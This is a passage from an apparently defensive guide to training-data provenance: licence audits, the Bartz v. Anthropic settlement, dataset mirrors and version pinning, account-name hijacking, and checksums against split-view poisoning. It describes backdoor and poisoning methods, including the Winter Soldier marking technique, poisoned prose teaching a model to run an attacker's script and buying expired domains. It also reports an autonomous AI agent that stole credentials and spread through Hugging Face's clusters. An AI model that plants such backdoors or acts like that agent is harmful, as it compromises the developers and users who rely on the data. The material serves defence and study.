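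The team calls all of this licence laundering, which stretches the term, because they include any case where a definite licence follows a missing one or one kind of licence replaces another, even if nobody granted rights they didn't have. Share-alike terms on a dataset were still present at the application in 4.7% of cases, against 95.1% for permissive terms. Part of that gap probably arises because so much software is permissively licensed that the final licence often matches the original by coincidence. It is also unsettled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. The figures are therefore better evidence that licence information gets lost than that anyone broke the law. They also cover only popular models whose makers declare their training data, and just 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face have such a declaration.

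A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence had been trained on a dataset without one. ImageNet-1K, The Pile and BookCorpus are among the most widely used. For a developer with limited time, checking a few dozen famous datasets properly will probably help more than scanning thousands of labels.

The July audit also contains a clear case of laundering in the ordinary sense. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books downloaded by Anthropic and other companies, circulated under an MIT label. The books came from Bibliotik, a pirate library, and their rights holders had given no permission. A developer who read only the licence conditions would have accepted Books3, because the reason to reject it appeared only when the books were traced to their first publication.

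### *Bartz v. Anthropic*: the same book, acquired in two ways

In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how the company got its books. One of Anthropic's founders downloaded Books3 in early 2021, knowing that it was pirated. The company then took at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. It could have bought books, but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog". In 2024 it switched to buying printed books. It bought millions, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

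Anthropic relied on fair use, an American rule that permits some copying without a licence. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for a single purpose, training, which would justify the downloads as well. Judge William Alsup disagreed because the company had also built a permanent general library and kept books there even after deciding not to train on them. He therefore judged the library and the training separately.

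He ruled that training on the books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". Scanning the purchased books was fair use too, because each digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic owned. But Anthropic had no right to keep pirated copies in its library. For at least two works by each author, the company had both a pirated copy and a purchased one, and only the pirated copy exposed it to damages, even though the text and the training were the same.

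The parties settled before trial for $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July, covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each before costs and fees, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. The authors gave up claims about past copying and training but kept any claims about what Anthropic's models produce and about anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards, so the settlement isn't a licence for future training.

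Several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a blog post for authors. By autumn both sides agreed that the settlement had taken effect, assuming the courts allow no late appeal. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website gave 15 November 2026 as the latest expected date for the first payments.

Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges, and the settlement makes it unlikely that a higher court will review it in this case. Jewitt and colleagues discuss two other rulings, which reached different results on fair use. The court in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* rejected fair use where the new product arguably competed with the original. The court in *Kadrey v. Meta* accepted fair use for training, based on the evidence before it, while a separate claim about sharing pirated files went ahead. Similar cases against Meta, Google and OpenAI were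 still running in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement*.

Whatever higher courts decide about training, a developer should record how it obtained every copy, as well as which works it holds. The case also shows that a licence is not the only lawful route in the United States, since Alsup approved both the scanning and the training even though Anthropic had no training licence for the books it bought.

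### Whether a licensed source is a trustworthy one

A commercial contract has some advantages, though a licence is not in itself a sign of quality. The developer knows who supplied the data and can demand corrections or compensation. The supplier delivers the files directly, so no stranger can swap them by buying a lapsed domain. The developer may often keep a copy as well. Of the five questions about who can alter a source, a contract improves the answer to the last (who is responsible for errors) and sometimes to the first (who can write to it).

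A contract doesn't make the content accurate, though. A publisher can validly license an archive full of mistakes, or one in which an intruder has rewritten old articles. It may promise that the data is clean without knowing about these problems. Standard open licences don't offer even that promise. They disclaim all warranties, so someone who downloads an MIT-licensed dataset and finds it poisoned has nobody to claim against.

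The supplier may also be the one who altered the data. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed how a dataset's owner could mark it so that any model trained on it can be identified. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both meaningless strings of tokens, and leaves both out of the dataset. An optimisation program then composes other text that would change the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as the secret pair would. The owner scatters this text through the dataset before release.

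To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's 20 likeliest guesses. The vocabulary in the experiments had 49,136 tokens, so a model that had never seen the dataset would pass for one token with a probability of 20/49,136, or about 1 in 2,500. For a response of n tokens the probability is

(20/49,136)^n

which for five tokens is about 1 in 10^17.

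The researchers trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Marked text had to make up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, or fewer than 500,000 of the 10 billion tokens used to train the largest model. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. For the largest model, the probability of getting the observed result by chance was below 10^-55. The models' scores on standard tests did not differ significantly from those of clean models.

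The purpose here was defensive and the secret was harmless. But a supplier with the same access could insert something worse, such as the plain-prose documents that Hu and colleagues used to teach a model to run an attacker's script. The customer would be unlikely to notice. Searching the dataset for the secret finds nothing, because it isn't there, and the supplier's checksum will match, because the supplier computed it after the insertion. To use the method, though, the owner has to know the architecture of the customer's model and how it divides text into tokens. The marked passages also come from an optimiser and don't read like ordinary prose, so a filter for strange text might remove some of them.

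A company that sells data under contract would risk its business by planting harmful text, which is a good reason to prefer a named supplier. That deterrent is much weaker for an anonymous account offering a free dataset, even if the dataset's licence is valid.

Openly licensed works are often open to public editing too. The Common Pile contains wikis, comments on GitHub projects and logs of public chat channels about Ubuntu, a free operating system. As far as the curators could tell, this material is all openly licensed or in the public domain, and a great many people could write to it. A vandal's edit to Wikipedia comes under the same licence as the text it replaced, so checking the licence again would not reveal the vandalism.

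A source can also be hard to tamper with and have no training licence. The second-hand books that Anthropic scanned are an example. Nobody can rewrite a printed page remotely, so an attacker would have had to get into the scanning process.

A developer often learns more from checking a licence than from the licence itself. To choose YouTube channels, the Common Pile's curators had to find out who was speaking and whether the material was original. They would have needed the same facts to judge whether a stranger could have inserted material. A developer who traces an item to its first publication learns who wrote it and who has handled it since, and should record those names along with the licence.

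## Keeping a copy: mirrors, fixed versions and deletion

A source can change after a developer has checked its writers and licence, and its data may no longer be acceptable. To train on the data it checked, the developer has to keep a copy and train only from that copy.

### From download to training

Downloads should go first to an isolated machine, because some datasets come with a small program that loads them or a settings file that the receiving software interprets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack in July that used both. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines, and the attacker, an autonomous AI agent system, collected credentials there and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public datasets. The isolated machine should hold no passwords or keys worth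 stealing, have no route to the rest of the network, and run no program that arrived with the data.

The developer uses that machine to scan the files for malware, check that their format and number are as expected, run its content filters and look at a sample. The NSA advises against storing anything suspicious and recommends digitally signing the dataset as it comes in. The signature, a code made with a secret key, lets others confirm who approved these exact files.

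The accepted files then go into write-once storage, where nobody can overwrite a file after saving it. If the developer later crops a picture, they save the cropped version as a new entry and document the change. The NSA warns about insiders as well as intruders, so very few people should be able to add files.

The copy also needs a name that includes its date or release number, and training jobs should read only from the copy with that name. A script that fetches missing files from the original website can undermine this, so it is safer for the job to stop when a file is missing.

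Once the files have been copied to a mirror, changes at the source no longer reach the training data, so a mirror is a good defence against split-view poisoning. It does not protect against harmful content already in the files when they were downloaded, such as a poisoned comment. It also creates a new target, since an attacker who can write to the mirror can change the training data without access to the source.

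### Pinning a version on Hugging Face

Hugging Face stores each dataset in Git, the software that most programmers use to record changes to their files. Each recorded state is called a commit and has a 40-character identifier, the commit hash, which Git computes from the files and their earlier history. A branch is a name that moves to the newest commit. A tag is a name, such as "v1.2", that the owner attaches to one commit.

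According to Hugging Face's *Loading methods*, a program that doesn't ask for a version gets the branch called "main", which is whatever the owner put there last. The alternatives look like this, for an invented dataset:

```
load_dataset("example-lab/news")                     # newest commit on "main"
load_dataset("example-lab/news", revision="v1.2")    # a tag
load_dataset("example-lab/news", revision="<hash>")  # one exact commit
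```

Hugging Face's user guide *Load* lists tags, branches and commit hashes as ways to choose a version, but only a commit hash fixes the contents. An owner can delete a tag and attach the same name to different files. A commit hash fixes even very large files, because Git replaces each one with a short pointer containing its SHA-256 checksum and size.

Using the latest version of a dataset is a poor choice even if its owner is honest. Two training runs a week apart may use different data under the same name, and afterwards nobody can work out which data each model learned from. Hugging Face asks users to pin a version for reproducibility in the notes to its loading software, *datasets 5.2.0*.

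Pinning a dataset to a version doesn't guarantee that the version will stay available. To save on storage, owners can permanently delete large files or "squash" a dataset's history into one commit. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* warns that neither can be undone, and that downloads of an old version fail if its files are gone. A developer who kept only the hash would then have no copy of the data.

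### Abandoned account names

A dataset's full name on Hugging Face is the owner's account name followed by the dataset's own name. When an owner renames an account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so other people's programs keep working. But if a stranger registers the old account name and uploads a dataset with the same dataset name, the redirection stops and those programs receive the stranger's files.

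In 2023, Legit Security's *Tens of thousands of developers were potentially impacted by the Hugging Face AIJacking attack* showed that this worked. The company's researchers collected old names from archived web pages and found tens of accounts that anyone could hijack. One was sberbank-ai, the former name of ai-forever, whose models had over 250,000 downloads in total. The researchers demonstrated the attack on models, but the same technique works for datasets. Hugging Face replied that it already had a mechanism for retiring popular names. That mechanism had missed sberbank-ai, and Hugging Face blocked the name by hand after the report.

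The weakness was still there two years later. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for deleted accounts whose models were still available elsewhere. They registered one such name and uploaded a replacement for a model that Google's Vertex AI listed as verified. When they deployed the model on Vertex AI, it gave them access to the environment running it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names open for registration. Google now scans for orphaned models every day.

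If the owner simply deletes the account, downloads fail until someone takes the name, and these failures may alert users. If the owner first transfers everything to a new account and then deletes the old one, users get no such warning, because downloads are redirected until someone takes the old name and still succeed after that.

Both teams were demonstrating the attack, and neither reported any criminal use of it. Pinning a commit hash is a good defence because the download fails if the stranger's repository doesn't contain the pinned commit. If the stranger uploads the original history to make the hash valid again, users get the original files.

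### Software Heritage and The Stack v2

A developer need not always run the mirror itself. Software Heritage, an archive that the French research institute Inria launched in 2016, collects public source code from GitHub and similar sites, along with its history. It gives every file an identifier computed from the contents. For a file containing only the word "hello" it is:

```
swh:1:cnt:b6fc4c620b67d95f953a5c1c1230aaab5db5a1b0
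```

The last 40 characters are a hash, computed in the same way as Git's. Unlike a web address, which gives only a location, this kind of identifier describes the file itself. If the author changes the code, the new version gets a new identifier, and the old identifier still refers to the old text.

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of more than 3 billion code files from the Software Heritage archive. The public version of The Stack v2 lists the files' identifiers without the code. Users fetch the files from Software Heritage, which requires an agreement for bulk downloads. This avoids the main danger of an address list, since users can recompute each file's hash and reject any file that doesn't match.

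The hash is SHA-1, which is older and weaker than SHA-256. In 2017 researchers constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 value. Making a harmful replacement with the same SHA-1 value as somebody else's file is much harder, but a cautious developer will also record SHA-256 values for its own copy.

Like any mirror, the archive keeps bad code as well as good. The developer also depends on it to stay online and keep the file, so it still makes sense to download a copy for training.

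### Why many datasets are lists of addresses

LAION, the non-profit that published LAION-5B, never offered a copy of the images. According to the 2022 datasheet for *LAION-5B*, the dataset was too large to archive, and LAION does not own the copyright in the images or captions.

Privacy is another reason. People who find their photograph through the list can ask the website to take it down. If it does, later downloaders will get nothing from that address. LAION's datasheet describes this as automatic removal from the dataset, but taking the photograph down doesn't affect copies already downloaded. This kind of removal also relies on the fact that the content at a listed address can change after the list is published, which is what makes split-view poisoning possible.

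Storage is a less convincing reason for large companies. In a discussion that a user had opened under the title *How many disk space will be consumed if downloading all images?*, a LAION member recalled figures of about 240 terabytes for all of LAION-5B and 100 for the English part. These were for pictures shrunk to at most about 384 pixels on the shorter side, so the originals would need more. Here is what a private copy would cost at Hugging Face's current rates, assuming that its volume discounts apply to the whole amount:

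| Collection | Terabytes | Price per terabyte per month | Cost per month | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 8 | $18 | $144 | $1,728 |
| The Stack v2, all files | 67.5 | $16 | $1,080 | $12,960 |
| LAION-5B, English part | 100 | $16 | $1,600 | $19,200 |
| LAION-5B, all images | 240 | $14 | $3,360 | $40,320 |

Keeping a second copy elsewhere doubles these figures. A cost of $40,000 a year is a lot for a student or a volunteer project, but small for anyone who can train on billions of images. As the LAION member pointed out, the hundreds of processors needed for that training cost far more than the disks.

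Users who work from a list may also get much less data than it promises. *ViMix-14M* (2025) reports that people who have to collect public video datasets from YouTube themselves get little usable material because of dead links and access limits. Its own 14 million pairs of videos and captions can be downloaded directly. LAION still publishes lists. Its new video collection, LAION-BVD, started from 1.3 billion addresses, from which LAION downloaded about 80 million videos. LAION's *Dataset Versions* offers several variants that contain only addresses and descriptive data.

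### LAION-5B and the copies that nobody could recall

On 19 December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 links in LAION-5B led to images that were, or probably were, child sexual abuse material. LAION had filtered the list before releasing it but missed these links. LAION (2024) says it immediately withdrew the dataset and every derived version it knew of and could reach, and urged users to delete or clean their copies. It also complained that it had learned of the findings from the press only one day before publication, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months.

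LAION then had to find the links to delete without opening them. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection keep hashes of known abuse images, and they supplied 16.2 million hashes of images and addresses. Thiel provided about 3,000 more. LAION could match these against its dataset only because it had already hashed the images in it. It had done so in early 2023 as a safeguard against tampering, after Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could replace the images behind a list of links.

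The search matched 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION thinks the other 1,228 were probably dead already. It calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" for links to material known to its partners, and uses the figure to reject claims that there were many thousands. That is too confident, because the true number could well be higher. These hashes match only identical files, so they would miss resized or recompressed copies of known images and any image that nobody had catalogued.

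LAION removed far more than the matches. It released the cleaned list, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 in two versions. The first leaves out about 65 million entries that image software had scored above 0.95 for unsafe content and whose captions contained suspicious keywords. For the stricter version, LAION lowered the threshold to 0.45 to exclude most pornography, which removed 176 million entries. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as leading to private information about children, although it could confirm this for only some of them.

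Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete every entry missing from the new one. There are tens of millions of these entries, most of them harmless. The harmless ones were included deliberately, because a list of just the 2,236 would be a directory of illegal images.

But LAION couldn't make anyone do this. It had distributed only links, and an unknown number of users had already downloaded the pictures. If a website deleted an illegal image in 2023, a mirror made in 2022 would still contain it. The new list also didn't change models that had already been trained, and ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024) named Stable Diffusion and Midjourney among the image generators that had used the database. People now have to submit their affiliation before downloading Re-LAION-5B, so LAION should have a better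 idea of whom to notify next time.

### Deleting from a fixed version

A mirror is supposed to be impossible to change, and sooner or later its owner will have to delete something from it. If the developer just removes the file, the dataset no longer matches its manifest, and a later auditor can't distinguish the deletion from tampering. The solution is to leave version 1's manifest alone, issue version 2 without the item, and record the removal. Here is an example with shortened, invented checksums:

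```
version 1        version 2        removal record
a.txt  71c0      a.txt  71c0
b.txt  e94d                       e94d  2026-12-01  privacy request
c.txt  05fa      c.txt  05fa
```

The auditor can confirm that version 2 and the removal record together account for every line of version 1, and that nobody has added or altered anything else. This works only if each item has its own checksum. Large datasets often pack thousands of items into one file, and removing a single item changes the whole file's checksum. The dataset's checksum should be computed from the manifest instead of the files, so that version 1's checksum can still be verified after b.txt is deleted.

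The record must not reveal the removed item. An address can lead people to it, so the developer should store addresses separately from checksums and delete the removed item's address. A checksum can also reveal a very short text. If the item was a telephone number, someone could compute the checksums of all possible numbers and look for the match. The developer should therefore keep entries for very short texts in a restricted record.

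Then the developer retires version 1. Training jobs have to switch to version 2, and someone has to delete the old files from backups and from the training machines. Hugging Face's software, for instance, keeps a local copy of each dataset it downloads. Some write-once systems prevent even administrators from deleting anything before a preset date. One way around this is to encrypt each item with its own key, stored elsewhere, and destroy the key when the item must be deleted.

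The NSA recommends using, "where feasible", a signed database that only allows additions, but acknowledges that older material may have to be deleted. Both are possible if the rule against deletion applies to the log of changes and not to the data.

Curators who publish on Hugging Face have a similar problem, because an ordinary deletion creates a new commit and anyone who pinned the old one can still download the file. To remove it completely, the curator has to delete the stored file itself or squash the history. Either step may break the version for everyone who pinned it, so the curator should publish the new version first and tell users which hash replaces the old one.

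### Privacy requests, withdrawn permission and corrections

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data. The organisation normally has a month to respond and can refuse in some cases, including for some research. If it has passed the data on, it must generally tell the recipients about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Telling recipients is often impossible when they downloaded the dataset anonymously.

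The developer also has to find the data to be deleted. A manifest lets the developer find a page by its address and identical copies by their checksum, but finding a person's name in the middle of a forum thread requires a searchable index of the text. After the deletion, the developer should use the removal record as a block list, because otherwise the next crawl will probably collect the same page again.

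If permission is withdrawn, whether existing copies must be deleted depends on the terms they were obtained under. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so an author who stops offering a work under one can't cancel the rights of people who already have it. A commercial contract may well require deletion when it ends. Some curators do more than the licence requires. The project behind The Stack lets programmers ask for their code to be removed, and its terms require users to move to the newest usable version. Users agree to this before they download, but the curators have no technical means of making them update.

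Courts can order deletion or forbid it. The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* required the company to destroy the book files it had taken from the two pirate libraries, except any it had a legal duty to preserve. A developer may therefore have to remove an item from the training store but keep it as evidence, with access restricted.

A developer can easily miss corrections because nobody is obliged to send them. A newspaper may fix a wrong figure the day after the copy was made, and the mirror will keep the wrong one for years. The developer can ask licensed publishers for notices of corrections, and check scientific papers against lists of retractions. For other sources, it has to make a new copy from time to time and compare it with the old one. Each new copy gives an attacker another chance, so it should go through the same quarantine and tests as the first. The developer should check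 the changed items most closely, since they contain both the corrections and any tampering.

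## Verifying a copy with checksums

Before training on a copy, a developer wants to know that its files are the ones somebody inspected. If the curator published checksums at the time of collection, checking this takes little effort, and it is very hard to make a different file pass. The main drawback is that most files that fail are harmless, at least when they come from the live web.

### The procedure

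The curator puts each item x through a hash function H, such as SHA-256, and publishes the result next to the item's address:

h = H(x)

Later, a user downloads whatever is at that address, x′, and computes H(x′). If H(x′) differs from h, the user discards x′. Carlini and colleagues proposed this check for datasets distributed as lists of addresses, and the NSA now recommends it. The check prevents split-view poisoning because if someone replaces a picture after the curator's visit, the new picture has a different checksum, however similar it looks.

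The curator has to compute the checksum h from the same download that it inspected. If it downloads the files again to hash them, and someone has swapped them since the inspection, h will match files that the curator never inspected.

The developer has to hash the downloaded bytes before processing them. *img2dataset* (Beaumont, 2021), the most popular program for downloading images from lists of links, resizes images to 256 pixels and recompresses them by default, so the files it saves won't match the curator's checksums. The program stores the checksum of each original with the saved files, but the developer needs a second set, computed from the processed files, to check those files later. The NSA recommends a check before every training run; if it fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database.

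For text, the curator also has to decide what to hash. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) published an index of 122 million documents from German university websites, with a checksum of the text extracted from each one. For PDFs they used a neural network that reads images of the pages and doesn't always produce the same text twice. When they downloaded a sample again in August 2026, only 36% of the PDFs that were still identical byte for byte yielded the stored text, so the other 64% would fail the check. Publishing a checksum of each PDF file as well would avoid this.

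A mismatch can also come from a broken connection, so it makes sense to try the download again before discarding anything.

### Hash trees, signatures and public logs

A single checksum can confirm that a whole archive downloaded correctly, but it cannot identify which item has changed. If the dataset is a list of web addresses, some of the images will always be missing and a single checksum would not match, so the curator has to publish one per image. A SHA-256 checksum is 32 bytes, so the checksums for a billion images come to 32 gigabytes. This is small compared with the images, but a lot to download for someone who wants to check one image.

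A hash tree, or Merkle tree, solves this problem. The curator hashes every item, joins the checksums in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one value remains, the root. Here is the tree for four items a, b, c and d, where + puts one value after another:

```
                 root = H(h12 + h34)
                /                   \
     h12 = H(h1 + h2)         h34 = H(h3 + h4)
       /         \              /         \
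  h1 = H(a)   h2 = H(b)    h3 = H(c)   h4 = H(d)
```

To prove that c belongs to the dataset, the curator supplies h4 and h12. The user hashes c, combines the result with h4, combines that with h12, and should arrive at the published root. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains that such a proof takes about log₂ n checksums for n items. For a billion items, that is 30 checksums, or 960 bytes. Two people with copies of the same dataset can also compare their trees from the top down, skipping every branch where the values agree, and find one altered item among a billion in about 30 steps.

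A Merkle tree protects only the data hashed into it. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on attacks on audio data, hashes each recording's label and identifier along with the sound file, so changing one label changes the root. One version of LAION-5B had checksums of each image's address and caption but not of the image itself, so they gave no protection against split-view poisoning. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) gives each column of a table its own branch, so a developer can trace a failed check to a particular column and row rather than to a block of bytes.

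If the checksums are on the same website as the data, an intruder can replace both, and the new data will pass the check. Digital signatures make this much harder. The curator signs the manifest or the root with a secret key, and users check the signature with a public key, which they should get from a different source. The intruder can still replace the files, but can't sign the new manifest without the secret key. The NSA advises organisations to sign the original data and to have whoever makes a later change sign the revised version. It also recommends signature methods that would withstand attacks by a quantum computer.

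A signature does not stop a curator from signing two different manifests and giving them to different users. Carlini and colleagues suggest a method already used on the web, where public logs record the certificates that identify secure sites. Anyone can read such a log, and its operator can add entries but cannot remove any without being caught. If every release of a dataset is logged, users can confirm that they all received the same release.

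*Atlas* (2025) proposes a log of this kind for signed records about datasets and models, built as a hash tree that only grows. The operator could still rewrite the entries and rebuild the tree, so outsiders have to keep copies of earlier roots to detect this. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a log for software tools that language models use, and makes its guarantee conditional on outsiders keeping such copies.

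A signed manifest with one checksum per item is probably enough for a developer's own mirror. A public log is more useful when many strangers depend on the same curator.

### The split-view study

Most of the evidence that image lists need checksums comes from a study by Carlini and colleagues, which appeared in 2023 and was revised in 2024. They wanted to know how much of ten well-known datasets a stranger could take over by buying expired domain names. They looked up every domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. Then they checked which expired domains were for sale.

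| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Cryptographic checksums of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Before the study |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Before the study |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | None |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added afterwards |
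| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | Added afterwards |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added afterwards |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | None |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | Added afterwards |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | Added afterwards |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | Added afterwards |

For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but new ones can have them too. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total, because its curators had taken nearly a year to collect it.

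Buying the domains would be useful only if people were still downloading the data. To check this, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived, answering every one with "not found" so that nobody's data was affected. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in a dataset and at least half of its requests to their domains were for that dataset. By this standard they saw more than 800 downloads in six months, including at least 29 a month for Conceptual Captions 3M and at least 10 a month for LAION-400M. The true numbers are probably higher, since the rule misses anyone who spreads a download over several machines or fetches only part of a list.

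They then tested whether so few images could affect a model. They replaced some pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text. In the first task, they tried to make the model assign a wrong label, such as "apple", to one particular picture. In the second, they tried to make the safety filter supplied with the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a harmless picture as unsuitable for work. They replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The attack succeeded for 60% of the targets in the first task and over 90% in the second.

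Those percentages are rough, because each task had only ten targets, all tested in one trained model, and the paper's appendix gives the second figure as 90%. This kind of attacker also can't change the captions, so the researchers had to find images that already had suitable ones, and they allowed a budget of $1,000 for this instead of $60. Even so, 1,000 images are a fortieth of the number $60 would buy in LAION-400M.

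The researchers looked for domains that had changed hands and begun serving different pictures, and found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they compared pictures by appearance on domains with more than ten images and found only the speculator who served advertisements. Checksums flagged two more domains, but in both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse temporarily and re-encoded the pictures. In LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none appeared malicious. This is fairly good evidence against a large attack on those two datasets at the time, but it doesn't rule out a small attack or a later one.

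The conference committee that accepted the paper complained that the attack works only where standard protections are missing, so it reveals no flaw in those protections. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked them, and that three more had been released without checksums since the first version of their paper. The reply exaggerates a little, because CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion images released in April 2023, included checksums. But the committee's point offers little reassurance to someone who has downloaded a dataset without them.

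### What strict checking costs: Conceptual Captions

Carlini and colleagues had the original files for Conceptual Captions 3M, so it is possible to work out what strict checking would have cost its users. This is what a developer would have had in 2023 under three policies:

| Policy | Images | Share of the original | Images that an attacker with $1,000 could have supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a mirror made in 2018 | 3.3 million | 100% | 0 |
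| Download again without checking | 2.9 million | 88% | about 2,640 |
| Download again and discard every mismatch | 1.1 million | 33% | 0 |

Strict checking discards 1.8 million changed images to exclude perhaps 2,640 (0.08% of 3.3 million) that the attacker could have bought, a ratio of about 680 to one. If the attacker could afford every expired domain in the dataset, which together hosted 1.04% of the images, the ratio would still be about 50 to one.

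The 2,640 images hardly overlap with the 1.8 million. The 2,640 were on dead domains, so unless somebody buys those domains, they are among the 400,000 images that no longer download. Practically all of the 1.8 million were harmless, as far as the search for real attacks could show. But the 2,640 figure covers only attackers who buy dead domains. The owner of a working site, or anyone who breaks into it, can also swap its pictures, and a checksum catches all of these swaps.

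The loss probably isn't random either. Busy commercial sites recompress their pictures every few years, which changes their checksums, while pictures on abandoned sites stay the same, so strict checking may skew a dataset towards abandoned sites.

Losses can be much worse for text. When Idahl and colleagues retried a sample of their index, 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs still downloaded. Only 5% of the web pages and 8% of the PDFs gave exactly the stored text, although 23% of the PDFs were identical files. About 75% of web pages from the June 2025 crawl still downloaded, compared with 19% of those from February 2013. The strictness of checksums explains only a small part of the loss, because a looser test that required most of a page's five-word sequences to match would have passed only about 9% of web pages.

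Discarding items loses even more data when they belong together. Documents in OBELICS, another dataset distributed as addresses, often contain several pictures. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) dropped a document if any of its pictures failed to download, and was left with half of the 141 million documents by June 2024. A checksum test applied the same way would remove still more. If each picture had a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, a document with five pictures would have only a 59% chance of being kept.

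These problems don't arise with files that nobody edits. In *Public Battery Field Data*, Masse (2026) assembled 37 sets of battery measurements, mostly from research archives such as Zenodo, where deposited files stay fixed, and published checksums so that users can confirm a download is complete. Strict checking should be almost no trouble for such sources, and there is little excuse for skipping it.

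The best policy for web images is to use a mirror, because no images are lost and an attacker cannot replace them. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) archives its images for this reason, and can do so because they are in the public domain. Anyone who has to download from an old list must either skip the checksums and accept a small risk of tampered images, or apply them and lose the many images that no longer match.

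### Why perceptual hashes don't solve this

A perceptual hash is a short value computed from a picture's appearance instead of its bytes. A simple version shrinks the picture to a small grey grid and records which squares are lighter than average. Resizing or recompressing hardly affects the grid, so two versions of one photograph get the same or nearly the same value. Most of the 1.8 million changed images would probably pass a check that compares these values.

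An attacker's pictures can also pass a perceptual hash check. Very different pictures can have similar hashes, and researchers have shown that software can alter a picture slightly until it produces a chosen hash. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) describes this for systems that scan people's devices for illegal images. Nobody has published a way to alter a file to produce a chosen SHA-256 hash. Carlini and colleagues therefore conclude that perceptual hashes would preserve more of a dataset but would not meaningfully prevent split-view poisoning.

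Even an unforgeable perceptual hash would miss some attacks, because it ignores small changes to an image. *Trainwreck* (2023) describes one such attack, which damages an image classifier by changing its training pictures so slightly that a person looking through them is unlikely to notice.

Perceptual hashes are still useful for sorting files whose checksums don't match. An error page or a domain speculator's advertisement will fail the perceptual check, since nobody designed it to pass. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, so its users can judge whether a change is likely to be benign, but the hashes offer little protection against deliberate deception.

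A developer who can't accept losing two thirds of a dataset could keep a changed picture only if it looks the same as before and its domain has had the same owner since the curator's visit. The researchers searched for real attacks in roughly this way. In Conceptual Captions 3M, these tests would have removed very little data, because only three of the domains they examined seemed to have changed hands and served changed files. The ownership test should exclude an attacker who buys expired domains, but it won't exclude the site's original owner or an intruder. Ownership records can also be incomplete, so this compromise doesn't replace checksums.

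### Who publishes checksums and who checks them

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the curators, six of the ten datasets added SHA-256 checksums of their images. PubFig and FaceScrub already had cryptographic checksums. LAION-400M's checksums are optional because, in the researchers' words, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". Nobody saved LAION-400M's original files from 2021, so its checksums were probably computed from a later download, and any image replaced before then would have received a valid checksum.

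Published checksums help only if users check their files against them. The researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each of two datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, and found that only one script per dataset could verify files. The FaceScrub script did so by default, while the PubFig script required users to run a second script.

For the large datasets most people use *img2dataset*, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. They added an option that discards any image with the wrong SHA-256 value. The program already computes a checksum for every image by default, but it compares checksums only if the user asks. With a list whose checksum column has the name "sha256", the setting is:

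```
--compute_hash "sha256" --verify_hash '["sha256","sha256"]'
```

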